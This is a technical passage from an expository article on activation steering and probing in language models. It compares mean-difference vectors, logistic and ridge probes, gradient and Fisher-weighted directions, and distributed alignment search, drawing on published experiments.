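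To test whether the mean difference or the classifier's weights are closer to the true direction of a concept, researchers added artificial concepts to images. They stamped a date and time onto some photographs of skin lesions and brightened some X-rays of children's hands. They also generated cartoon birds in which a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, determines the species. Because they could produce the same image with and without the concept, they could measure how adding it changed the network's internal vector. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image network, the mean difference was closer to this change than the classifier's weights were, although the weights separated the images better.

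The mean difference's better alignment is unsurprising, because the average of the changes between paired images is itself a difference between two averages. The test therefore favors the mean difference almost by construction. The experiments that used the vectors for a further task are more informative.

One of these tasks was to measure how much the network relies on a concept. The standard method is to compute how the output would respond to a small step along the concept vector, then find the share of images for which the output increases. A share of 0.5 suggests that the concept doesn't matter. Every part of the birds was random except the one that defines each species, so the networks had to rely on that part, and a correct test should give a share far from 0.5. The mean difference gave a share as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks that Pahde and colleagues trained. The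 classifiers' weights did the same in ResNet18 but gave shares closer to 0.5 in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0.

The other task was to stop a network from relying on an irrelevant feature. In the skin dataset, the stamp appeared only on photographs of melanoma, so the network learned to treat it as a sign of cancer. When Pahde and colleagues put the stamp on every test image, VGG16's accuracy fell from 82% to 28%. They then continued training with a penalty on the output's sensitivity to the concept vector. With weight vectors from four kinds of linear classifier, accuracy on the stamped images rose to between 30% and 37%. With the mean difference, it rose to 69%, and accuracy on clean images was still 80%.

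For ResNet18 on the X-rays, however, a logistic regression vector restored accuracy on brightened images to 74%, while the mean difference restored it only to 67%. On the stamped skin images, the mean difference did best for ResNet18 but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. Pahde and colleagues also recommend the classifier's weights for detecting whether a concept is present.

These experiments are about how a network's output depends on a direction, so they are closer to steering than a detection test is. But the correction method retrains the network instead of adding a vector to its internal state, and a direction that works well for one may not work well for the other.

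### Adding the discriminant to a hidden state

In the two-dimensional example, only fame and random noise affect the second coordinate. Adding the mean difference, $(2, 0)$, leaves that coordinate alone and changes only truth. The discriminant has a negative second entry, so adding it also changes fame.

Marks and Tegmark's scaling rule turns the discriminant into the steering vector $(1.36, -0.93)$. In terms of the two features, this is

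$$(1.36, -0.93) \approx 1.03 \times (2, 0) - 1.16 \times (0.6, 0.8) .$$

The edit moves a false statement slightly more than the full distance toward truth. It also lowers the city's fame by 1.16, more than half of fame's standard deviation of 2. This drop barely affects the probe's score, because the discriminant is almost at right angles to the fame direction. The negative weight that keeps fame out of the score when one reads the hidden state also changes fame when one adds the vector to that state.

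This plausibly explains the experiments on truth. The probe's vector changes other features along with truth, while the mean difference changes only truth. This assumes that the other features are unrelated to the label. If true statements were more often about famous cities, the mean difference would also include some of the direction for fame.

Even when that assumption holds, the unwanted change in fame doesn't necessarily make the discriminant a weaker steering vector, because the effect depends on how the later layers respond. Suppose they respond only to the dot product of the hidden state with some vector $r$, and both steering vectors have length one. If $r = (1, 0)$, the mean difference has an effect of 1 and the discriminant 0.83. If $r = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to fame, the mean difference has an effect of 0.80 and the discriminant 1.00. The second case is plausible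 because the later layers could also benefit from reading truth without interference from fame. The geometry therefore proves that the best probe and the mean difference are different directions, but not that the mean difference steers better.

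## What decides how strongly a direction changes the output?

How much adding a direction to a hidden state changes the output depends on the later layers. Labeled hidden states don't show what those layers do, so that information has to come from the model itself.

### The gradient

Pick a number that steering should raise, such as how strongly the model favors TRUE over FALSE as the next word, and call it $m(h)$, a function of the hidden state at the edited layer. Its gradient $g$ lists how fast $m$ rises as each coordinate of $h$ increases. For a small push $d$,

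$$m(h + d) \approx m(h) + g \cdot d .$$

The dot product equals the length of $g$ times the length of $d$ times the cosine of the angle between them. So among pushes of equal length, the one along $g$ has the largest effect (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and a push at right angles to $g$ has none.

The gradient $g$ is simple at the last layer. The model has a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary, and a token's raw score, or logit, is essentially the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state. If $m$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", then $g$ is the vector for "are" minus the vector for "is". In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) steer along this gradient in several small steps. They prove that steering along the vector for "are" alone increases $m$ less, and can even decrease it if the logit of "is"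 rises more than the logit of "are".

One experiment compared a gradient method with three methods that take the direction from a trained probe. Each method was used to change the grammatical number of the subject in Wikipedia sentences, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gradient method scored 0.87 on a measure that rewards changing the grammatical number and leaving an unrelated property alone, and the best probe-based method scored 0.77. However, a separate probe judged whether the edit had succeeded. The experiment did not judge success by the words the model went on to produce, so it provides little evidence about steering the output.

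### Limiting the side effects

Length isn't necessarily the right thing to hold equal. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that pushes of equal length can change the model's predictions by very different amounts. They measure the change by KL divergence, which is zero without a push and never negative. It therefore has no first-order term, and for small pushes it is approximately

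$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F d ,$$

where the matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. For an edit to the final hidden state, $d^\top F d$ is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its current probability. A push that raises every logit equally costs nothing, because the probabilities stay the same.

In *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same cost applies to earlier layers. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the edited one, and $H$ is the Fisher information at the last layer, then $F = J^\top H J$. To raise $m$ by a given amount as cheaply as possible, one minimizes the cost while holding $g \cdot d$ fixed. As in the derivation of the Fisher discriminant, the two gradients must be parallel at the minimum. So $Fd$ is a multiple of $g$, and

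$$d \propto F^{-1} g .$$

Suppose $g = (3, 4)$ and $F$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 16. The push $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one and lies along the gradient, raises $m$ by 5 and gives $\tfrac{1}{2}v^\top F v = 5.3$. The push $v = (1.5, 0.125)$, which lies along $F^{-1}g$, also raises $m$ by 5 but gives only $\tfrac{1}{2}v^\top F v = 1.25$, although it is about 1.5 times as long.

There are now several directions to keep apart.

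| Direction | Formula | Source of information | What it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (Fisher discriminant) | $S^{-1}v$ | Labeled hidden states | Detects the concept |
| Pattern (mean difference) | $v$ | Labeled hidden states | Describes how states change with the concept |
| Gradient | $g$ | Later layers | Changes the output most for a given length |
| Cheapest push | $F^{-1}g$ | Later layers | Changes the output most for given side effects |

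The filter uses the inverse of $S$, which describes how hidden states vary, while the least disruptive push uses the inverse of $F$, which describes how sensitive the predictions are. The mean difference need not be parallel to $g$ or to $F^{-1}g$.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the correction by $F$ matters. They steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B to change the form of a verb, for example from "run" to "runs". They used each method to reach the same probability of the new form relative to the old one, then compared how much the methods disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens. The numbers below are median ratios of each method's disturbance to that of their own method, which repeatedly recalculates $F^{-1}g$. For the two larger models, the numbers cover only early and middle layers.

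| Push along | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Gradient | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The two rows cover partly different cases, because each comparison includes only cases where both methods reached the target. Still, the mean difference did about as well as the gradient, even though it contains no information about the later layers.

It also had smaller side effects than Wang and colleagues' method in about 30% of cases. The formula for side effects is accurate only for small pushes, and it counts every change in the predictions, including the intended one. On the larger models, the researchers also had to approximate $F$ because the full calculation would have taken too much compute.

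### What if the model reads the concept as the probe does?

Suppose the later layers respond to a concept only through the dot product of the hidden state with the probe's weights. The gradient then points along the probe. Adding a unit vector along the mean difference changes this dot product only $\cos\varphi$ times as much as adding one along the probe, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two directions. At the angles Sadeghi and Becker measured, $\cos\varphi$ is between a quarter and just under a half.

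This is evidence against the simple explanation that the probe steers badly because its weights also cancel noise. Later layers could benefit from canceling the same noise, and if training had given them the best linear readout, the best probe would also be the strongest steering direction per unit of length.

Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean difference steers truthfulness more strongly than the probe direction when side effects are equal. Either the later layers weight truth information differently from the probe, or pushing along the probe direction disturbs other predictions so much that the push has to be weaker to match side effects. Neither possibility fully explains why the mean difference does better, and researchers have proposed several further reasons.

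### A guarantee when the readout is unknown

Soon after Marks and Tegmark's experiment, Nora Belrose proposed an explanation in a post for EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. Researchers usually don't know what weights the later layers use, and the labels may not match the model's own concept, for example if people labeled some common misconceptions as true. Belrose therefore asked which push has the best worst-case effect.

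Let the model's readout be $\beta \cdot h + \alpha$, with $\beta$ unknown. The main assumption is that this readout predicts the labels better than any constant guess, as measured by a loss that is convex and never rises as a score moves toward the correct label. Logistic loss is one example. Belrose calls such a readout admissible and proves that, among all pushes of length one, a push along the mean difference $v$ has the largest worst-case effect across admissible readouts.

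We first show that $\beta \cdot v$ must be positive. If it weren't, the true statements would score no higher on average than the false ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with its class average can't increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, since this never lowers the score of a true statement or raises that of a false one. But now every statement has the same score, so the original readout was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

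Conversely, any $\beta$ with $\beta \cdot v > 0$ becomes admissible with a suitable positive scale and offset. If a push $u$ isn't along $v$, it has a component at right angles to $v$, so we can choose a $\beta$ with a small positive component along $v$ and a large component opposing that part of $u$. Pushing along $u$ lowers this admissible readout, so only a push along $v$ raises every admissible readout.

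In the earlier example with truth and fame, a readout with weights $(0.4, 0.9)$ is admissible up to scale. A push of length one along the Fisher discriminant lowers this readout by about 0.2, while the same push along the mean difference raises it by 0.4. But the readout puts only 61% of true-false pairs in the right order, and a model that answers questions about truth well presumably does better. If we rule out readouts this poor, pushes along some other directions near the mean difference can't lower the readout either.

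The theorem also guarantees only the sign of the effect. An admissible readout can have an arbitrarily small component along $v$, so there is no minimum effect above zero. This makes the mean difference a safe choice for someone who knows nothing about the later layers, but the theorem doesn't explain why the mean difference should beat a probe by a wide margin in a particular model. As Belrose points out, if $\beta$ is known, the best push of a given length is along $\beta$.

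### Vectors that measure and vectors that change

We know how a language model computes logits from its final hidden state, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses this to relate probing to steering. The difference between the logits of "queen" and "king" is the dot product of the final hidden state with the difference between the two word vectors. If the vector differences for "woman" and "man" and for other such pairs point the same way, their common direction can serve as a probe for gender.

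A steering vector for gender should raise this measurement and leave other concepts alone. Capitalization can vary independently of gender, so the steering vector should be at right angles to the direction that measures capitalization, which runs from "king" to "King". It should also be at right angles to the measuring direction of every other independent concept. Enough of these conditions fix the steering vector's direction, which generally differs from the measuring direction for gender. If the measuring directions for gender and capitalization overlap, adding the gender direction also changes capitalization.

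This gives a reason to expect the mean difference to steer with few side effects. Suppose two prompts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", lead to different predictions about gender and the same predictions about everything else. The difference between their final hidden states is then a steering vector by definition, and an average over many such pairs would be one too. But this doesn't imply that the mean difference shifts the output toward the concept more than any other vector of the same length.

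Prompts that differ so neatly are hard to find, so Park and colleagues calculated steering vectors from word vectors instead. They assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of an independent one. This narrows the possible formulas without settling on a single one, and they chose the simplest:

$$\text{steering vector} = C^{-1} \times \text{measuring vector} ,$$

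where $C$ is the covariance of the word vectors. They call the matching way of measuring angles, $a^\top C^{-1} b$, a causal inner product. Independent concepts should be at right angles under it.

The formula is a special case of $F^{-1}g$. The measuring vector is the gradient of a difference between logits. At the last layer, $F$ is the covariance of the word vectors weighted by each word's current probability, and $C$ is the same covariance with equal weights.

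In LLaMA-2-7B, adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most probable next word instead of "king", but barely changed the odds of "King" relative to "king".

Most of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but this is weak evidence for their choice of $C$. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the same transformation makes almost any concepts look perpendicular, including joy and sadness, categories of randomly chosen words, and concepts built from the word vectors of an untrained model.

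A successor paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), replaced the equal weights with the model's actual probabilities and recalculated them after every small step. It describes adding a probe's weights directly to a hidden state as a "type mismatch", for the same reason that the two respond differently to a change of units. When the researchers steered Gemma-3-4B from "maintain" to "maintains" by plain addition, some of the probability went to unrelated words such as "to". Their corrected method moved probability directly from one verb form to the other.

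Plain addition worked better with the mean difference of the final hidden states. For several concepts, adding it kept the total probability of the paired words roughly constant and changed the other predictions little, although their ranking could still shift. This fits the view that the mean difference is already a displacement and needs no conversion. But this evidence covers only the last layer, and most steering is done in earlier layers.

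### Staying close to ordinary states

Another possible advantage of the mean difference is that it follows directions in which the hidden states already vary, whereas the discriminant favors directions in which they vary little. We can measure how unusual a push $d$ is by its length in standard deviations of the scatter, $\sqrt{d^\top S^{-1} d}$. By this measure, a push along the discriminant is always at least as unusual as an equally long push along the mean difference. In the example with truth and fame, the push along the discriminant measures 2.0 standard deviations and the push along the mean difference measures 1.6.

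The later layers were trained on the states that the model normally produces, so they may respond unpredictably to others. Entesari and colleagues describe strong steering as a risk because it can push hidden states away from naturally occurring ones and degrade the text. This plausibly explains only part of the gap between detection and steering. An unusual state does no harm if whatever is unusual about it doesn't affect the later layers, and a large enough push along the mean difference also moves the state far from any ordinary one.

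### Concepts that are separable but do not steer

If the later layers barely respond to a direction, pushing along it should do little, however well it separates the classes. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested a low-compute way of finding where they respond. The logit lens converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into logits as if the remaining layers did nothing. Billa's measure, linear accessibility, is the share of prompts for which the correct next token then has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary.

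Billa built 25 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia" and "mammal" or "bird", and could measure steering for 24 of them. For each concept, Billa added the mean difference at each layer in turn and recorded the largest rise in the probability of a target answer. Steering worked better for concepts with higher peak accessibility, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

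Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a peak accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models, although only 10 to 14 concepts remained in each.

The clearest cases of directions that separate examples without steering the output come from five larger sets of prompts, including arithmetic and sequences such as the days of the week. In Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression probe classified more than 93% of examples correctly at every layer, but accessibility was zero up to layer 15, and steering at the early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. For arithmetic, steering at the probe's most accurate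 layer raised it by 0.113, close to the 0.130 at the best layer. Probe accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to which layer to steer, although the layer where it is highest sometimes works nearly as well as the best one.

Billa steered with the mean difference throughout, so the failures at early layers can't be due to the way a probe tilts its weights. Even the mean difference does nothing at a layer where the rest of the model doesn't respond to it.

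High accessibility doesn't guarantee effective steering either. For even and odd numbers in Gemma-2-2B, accessibility peaked at about 0.27, but steering toward "odd" raised that word's probability by less than 0.01. When Billa converted the steering vector into logits, more than 13,000 tokens ranked above "odd". The vector was also short, with a length of 14 compared with 113 for the one that distinguishes Europe from Asia. The effect of a small push is $g \cdot d$, so a short vector has a small effect even if it points the right way. Differences in length may therefore account for some of the correlation across concepts. Billa names gender as another exception, but gives its effect as 0.012 in one place and 0.151 in another.

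Accessibility is a rough substitute for the gradient because it skips the remaining layers. Marks and Tegmark's edits at the end of a statement changed the answer several tokens later, but we wouldn't expect the logit lens to show TRUE at the edited position, where the next word is something else. The gradient of the final answer includes such effects because it is computed through every later layer and token.

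## Why can a weakly regularized probe read well and steer nothing?

Canceling a feature such as fame helps a probe detect truth, but it also tilts the probe's direction, and collecting more examples would not remove that tilt. Fitting can distort the direction in a second way. With thousands of coordinates and limited data, a fit without a penalty puts large weights on directions along which the hidden states hardly vary. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby et al.) derives this for probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, and finds that these probes can read the number accurately yet have almost no effect when used for steering.

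### How quiet directions get large weights

Ordinary least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared prediction errors over $n$ examples as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty, $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, to that sum. Both are easiest to analyze along the principal components of the hidden states, which are the perpendicular axes of their scatter over the whole dataset. Coordinates along different components are uncorrelated, so once we subtract the averages, the problem splits into a separate one for each component. If $z_j$ is example $j$'s coordinate along one component and $f_j$ is its target, the weight on that component minimizes

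$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n} ,$$

where $c$ is the covariance of the coordinate with the target and $\sigma^2$ is the coordinate's variance.

Now take a component that has nothing to do with the target. Its true covariance is zero, but in a finite sample the products $z_j f_j$ don't cancel exactly, and $c$ has a typical size of $\sigma \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, the weight is then about

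$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma \sqrt{n}} ,$$

which grows without bound as $\sigma$ shrinks. With a penalty, the denominator can't fall below $\lambda/n$. The weight is at most about $\sigma \sigma_f \sqrt{n} / \lambda$, which goes to zero as $\sigma$ shrinks.

Suppose a probe is fit to 10,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One component carries the signal, with a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target, so its weight is 0.25. A hundred other components are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each typically has a sample covariance of 0.0001 with the target, and therefore a weight of about 1. Together these weights form a vector of length about 10, so the cosine between the probe and the signal component is about 0.025.

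The probe still reads well because the hidden states barely vary along the quiet components. These components add noise to the score with a standard deviation of about 0.1, while the signal contributes 0.5. But steering with the probe pushes the hidden states almost entirely along the quiet components. A penalty of $\lambda = 100$ leaves the signal's weight almost unchanged, cuts the weight on each quiet component to about 0.01, and raises the cosine to 0.93.

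As the penalty grows, every denominator approaches $\lambda/n$, so the weights become proportional to the covariances. With two classes, the covariance of the hidden state with the label is a multiple of the mean difference, so the probe's direction approaches that difference. With no penalty and ample data, the same regression gives the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker compare probing and steering along a similar family of directions between these two extremes.

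### Learning a direction from its effects

To judge whether the model responds to the direction a probe has found, it helps to compare that direction with one chosen for its effects. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for finding the second kind, called Distributed Alignment Search (DAS).

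DAS uses swaps like Marks and Tegmark's, in which part of the network's internal state on one input (the source) replaces the corresponding part on another input (the base). Geiger and colleagues illustrate DAS with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of the two hidden neurons mixes both inputs.

Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first value with the source's should make the answer true. But copying the first neuron's activation from the source brings the network's sum to only 1.54, below its threshold of 1.8. Undoing the rotation before the swap and restoring it afterwards gives a sum of 1.88 and the correct answer. The network represents the two values along separate directions, but those directions don't match its neurons.

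In a language model nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. For a single direction $u$ of length one, the swap is

$$h_{\text{base}} + (u \cdot h_{\text{source}} - u \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,u .$$

The search starts from a random $u$ and adjusts it by gradient descent to bring the output after the swap as close as possible to the output implied by the source's value. The direction is not trained to predict the target from the hidden state.

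Finding a direction this way doesn't prove that the model normally uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a DAS direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the position of names in a sentence, although the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. The swap had activated a normally dormant pathway. The paper argues that this is less likely in the residual stream, where Emneby and colleagues worked.

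### Hidden states of a Markov chain and years of birth

Their first testbed was a small transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream, which Shai, Marzen and colleagues had trained for *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). It was trained to predict the next symbol from a hidden Markov model. This process moves at random among three hidden states and emits a symbol, A, B or C, at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can do no better than keep a probability for each state and update it after every symbol. A linear regression could read these three probabilities from the residual stream and reproduced the fractal pattern they form.

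This testbed is useful because the correct output for any set of beliefs is known exactly. Emneby and colleagues used every sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. To steer, they made the smallest edit that changed the probe's reading by the desired amount, then compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with the correct ones.

The second testbed was year of birth in Llama-2-7B. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) had already shown that such a property can be steered. Pushing Llama-2-13B's representation of Karl Popper further along one direction moved the model's answer from 1902 to 1929, 1932 and 1941. So if a probe fails to steer here, it is probably not because there is no usable direction.

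Emneby and colleagues wrote 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next token gives the decade. They fitted their probes to the hidden state after layer 8 at the end of the name, then swapped the component of that state along each direction between pairs of people. They measured the output as the expected decade, which is the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities. If the swapped-in component comes from someone born in the 1980s and the expected decade after the swap is 5, the squared error is (8 − 5)² = 9. The intervention loss is the average of these errors. The probe loss is also a mean squared error. For birth years, it equals the share of the variance that the probe leaves unexplained, because the researchers scaled the years to have a variance of 1.

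| Testbed and direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
| Markov model, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 29° |
| Markov model, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth year, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Birth year, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Birth year, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

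The unpenalized birth-year probe leaves only 7% of the variance unexplained, but swapping along its direction gives the same loss as not intervening. The ridge probe reads less accurately but roughly halves the intervention loss. The DAS direction steers best but is by far the worst to read from. Even the DAS direction gives only partial control. The root-mean-square error between the model's expected decade and the source's is 3.7 decades without a swap, 2.7 with the ridge direction and 2.5 with DAS.

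The weights are where the derivation predicts. Emneby and colleagues measured each component's covariance with birth year on half of the prompts, using axes computed from the other half. The covariance was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of the 4,096 components. Noise alone would leave about 11 outside that range, so many of the 120 that fell outside have a real relationship to birth year.

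Components that do nothing individually could still affect the output in combination. The researchers ran DAS on only the 100 components with the largest weights in the unpenalized probe and found no direction that moved the output. These 100 hold 35% of the probe's squared weight, so this check did not cover the components that hold the other 65%.

The best ridge probe on Llama largely ignores the top principal component, which has a variance of 25,570, so ridge regression doesn't simply pick the direction with the most variance. But the penalty can be too strong. When it increased past its best value, the intervention loss rose again in both testbeds, and on Llama the probe turned away from the DAS direction. Noise may explain this too. With 8,000 prompts, chance would give the top component a covariance of about 1.8 with birth year, more than the signal component has in the example above.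 A moderate penalty still divides that covariance by the component's high variance, but a very large one no longer does.

### Is this just overfitting?

Least squares is unstable along low-variance directions, which can make a probe steer badly even when it predicts held-out examples well. Statisticians have long known about this instability, but they usually treat it as a problem for predicting new data.

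Emneby and colleagues fitted both probes on Llama to 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The unpenalized probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the fitted prompts to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. A researcher comparing the two on new people would choose the ridge probe, but someone who had only the unpenalized probe might still be satisfied, since it explains roughly 62% of the variance in held-out birth years.

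On the Markov model, the unpenalized probe had a much lower loss on new sequences than the ridge probe (0.00043 against 0.0049), but steering with it had no effect on the output. Sampling noise can't explain this in the main experiment, which used every sequence. The formula inflates any small covariance along a low-variance direction, including a real one that recurs in new data, and the rest of the network may ignore that direction. Emneby and colleagues leave open where the covariance comes from.

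This testbed is an extreme case, though. A single direction holds 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight, and the hidden states' variance along it is about $10^{-18}$. That variance may well be rounding error, because the hidden states come from the network's final normalization step, which ordinarily subtracts the average coordinate from every state and so leaves one direction with no variation.

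### Small pushes along quiet directions

A swap copies a value from the source person's hidden state, so the edited state stays fairly close to ordinary ones. But this also makes swaps short along any direction in which hidden states vary little. Based on the variances in the table, a typical swap along the ridge direction on Llama is about 13 times as long as one along the unpenalized probe. Differences in length complicated Marks and Tegmark's comparison in the same way.

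The angles don't depend on length. At 85 degrees, about 9% of a push along the unpenalized probe lies along the DAS direction, compared with 90% for the ridge probe. If the model responded only to that component, pushes of equal length would still steer about ten times as strongly along the ridge probe. So direction and length both contribute to the difference in steering. The swaps don't rule out that a much longer push along the unpenalized probe, which additive steering allows, would have an effect.

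### Choosing the penalty

Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty from about a dozen values by intervention loss. This gave the ridge probe an advantage over the unpenalized probe, but a limited one, because each candidate was fitted only to predict the target and the selection could only choose among the resulting directions. They recommend choosing the penalty this way to anyone who wants a regression probe to find a direction that the model uses.

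Researchers usually choose the penalty by how well the probe predicts. For example, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used cross-validation to set the penalty for ridge probes that read dates and places from Llama-2. Predictive performance may give little guidance about steering, because it can stay nearly the same across a wide range of penalties. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), changing the penalty on a hallucination probe by a factor of 10,000 changed its AUROC by at most 0.8%.

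Gao and colleagues also used held-out accuracy to choose the penalty for their logistic probe, RAPTOR. Across six models and six datasets, it classified 86.6% of test examples correctly at the best layers, compared with 83.6% for a fixed penalty and 82.7% for the mean difference. Tuning the penalty also made the direction more stable. When the researchers repeatedly dropped a fifth of the examples and refitted the probe, the median cosine between the resulting directions was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the fixed penalty. The mean difference was more stable than either, at 0.99.

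The evidence that RAPTOR steers well is weaker. Gao and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, but they count an edit as successful when the hidden state reaches a target score on the probe, and they calculate the steering strength from that same score. The unpenalized probe on the Markov model would also pass this test, since the edits change its score by exactly the amount requested. In a separate test, a language model rated the sentiment of steered text from 1 to 10. RAPTOR averaged 2.9, a method that represents a concept as a distribution over directions averaged 2.1, and unsteered text averaged 1.7. That comparison didn't include the mean difference.

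RAPTOR also rescales the data in a way that can weaken the penalty's protection. It divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $s$ before fitting, then divides the fitted weight by $s$ to return to the original units. For a least-squares probe with uncorrelated coordinates, the final weight would be

$$\frac{c}{s^2\,(1 + \lambda/n)} .$$

After rescaling, the penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor, so low-variance coordinates keep their inflated share of the probe's weight. The coordinates of real hidden states are correlated, though, and the penalty still suppresses low-variance combinations of them, which gives some protection. Bajwa and Poesio likewise apply a strong penalty to rescaled hidden states in their safety probes. A probe trained with a penalty may therefore still have this problem.

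### Does it happen with two classes?

Emneby and colleagues tested one language model and one property, and their derivation covers continuous targets, whereas most probes are logistic and separate two classes. Shafran and Geva's results suggest that probes for two-class concepts also contain parts that help detection but do little for steering. They studied 50 concepts in four models and measured how sensitive the output is to small pushes in different directions. For pushes of equal length, the output was 26% more sensitive to a push along the mean difference than to one along a linear probe's direction.

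They then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the greatest effect on the output. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The steering score, which combines how strongly the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is, rose by 118% in Gemma-2-9B, 57% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% in Mistral-7B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the mean difference. But Shafran and Geva didn't select the directions by variance, so the discarded ones didn't necessarily have low variance.

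Some logistic probes don't need this repair. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that the logistic regression and mean-difference directions for compassion had average cosines of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. Two directions that close can hardly steer differently. For honesty, the cosines were 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more.

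## Where between the best probe and the mean difference does each task work best?

Comparing a probe with the mean difference shows only which of those two directions works better. Sadeghi and Becker tested detection and steering at 14 points along a continuous path of directions, from a discriminant strongly corrected for within-class scatter to the mean difference. For both concepts and in all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was.

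### A path between the two directions

The Fisher discriminant takes the mean difference $v$ and divides its component along each axis of the within-class scatter by the variance along that axis. Sadeghi and Becker first add a constant $\lambda$ to every variance:

$$w_\lambda \propto (S + \lambda I)^{-1} v ,$$

where $S$ is the within-class covariance and $I$ is the identity matrix. They then scale the result to length one. Along an axis with variance $e$, the formula divides the component of $v$ by $e + \lambda$. As with the ridge penalty, a very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, and a smaller one corrects more strongly for scatter.

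The same $\lambda$ can be large for one model and negligible for another, because their hidden states are on different scales. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate (the mean of the diagonal entries of $S$). In their experiments, $\tau$ is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. At $\lambda = \tau$, the formula gives equal weight to the measured covariance and to one with the same total variance spread evenly over all directions.

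In the earlier example with truth and fame, the variances along the two axes are 4.25 and 0.25, so $\tau = 2.25$. The Fisher discriminant is 34 degrees from the mean difference and has an AUROC of 0.989. At $\lambda = \tau$, the angle is 21 degrees and the AUROC is 0.962. At $\lambda = 10\tau$, the angle is 4 degrees and the AUROC is 0.883, close to the mean difference's 0.862. Detection always improves as $\lambda$ decreases here, but only because the example treats the covariance as known.

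### Why the path doesn't start at the Fisher discriminant

Researchers have to estimate the covariance, often from fewer examples than there are coordinates. LLaMA's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and Sadeghi and Becker estimated the covariance for sentiment from 1,000 reviews. Those reviews can vary around their two class averages in at most 998 independent directions. The estimated variance is exactly zero in the other 3,098, so $S$ has no inverse.

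The formula still works for any $\lambda$ above zero, but it divides the components of $v$ in directions with no observed within-class variation by $\lambda$ alone. As $\lambda$ shrinks, these components outgrow all the others, so the path starts at the part of $v$ that lies in those directions.

Jung (2016), in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*, analyzed the same path for data with many more coordinates than examples, such as gene measurements. Statisticians call the path's small-$\lambda$ end the maximal data piling direction, because every training example in a class gets the same score along it. This direction detects the class perfectly in the training examples, but new examples will vary in directions where the training examples happened not to.

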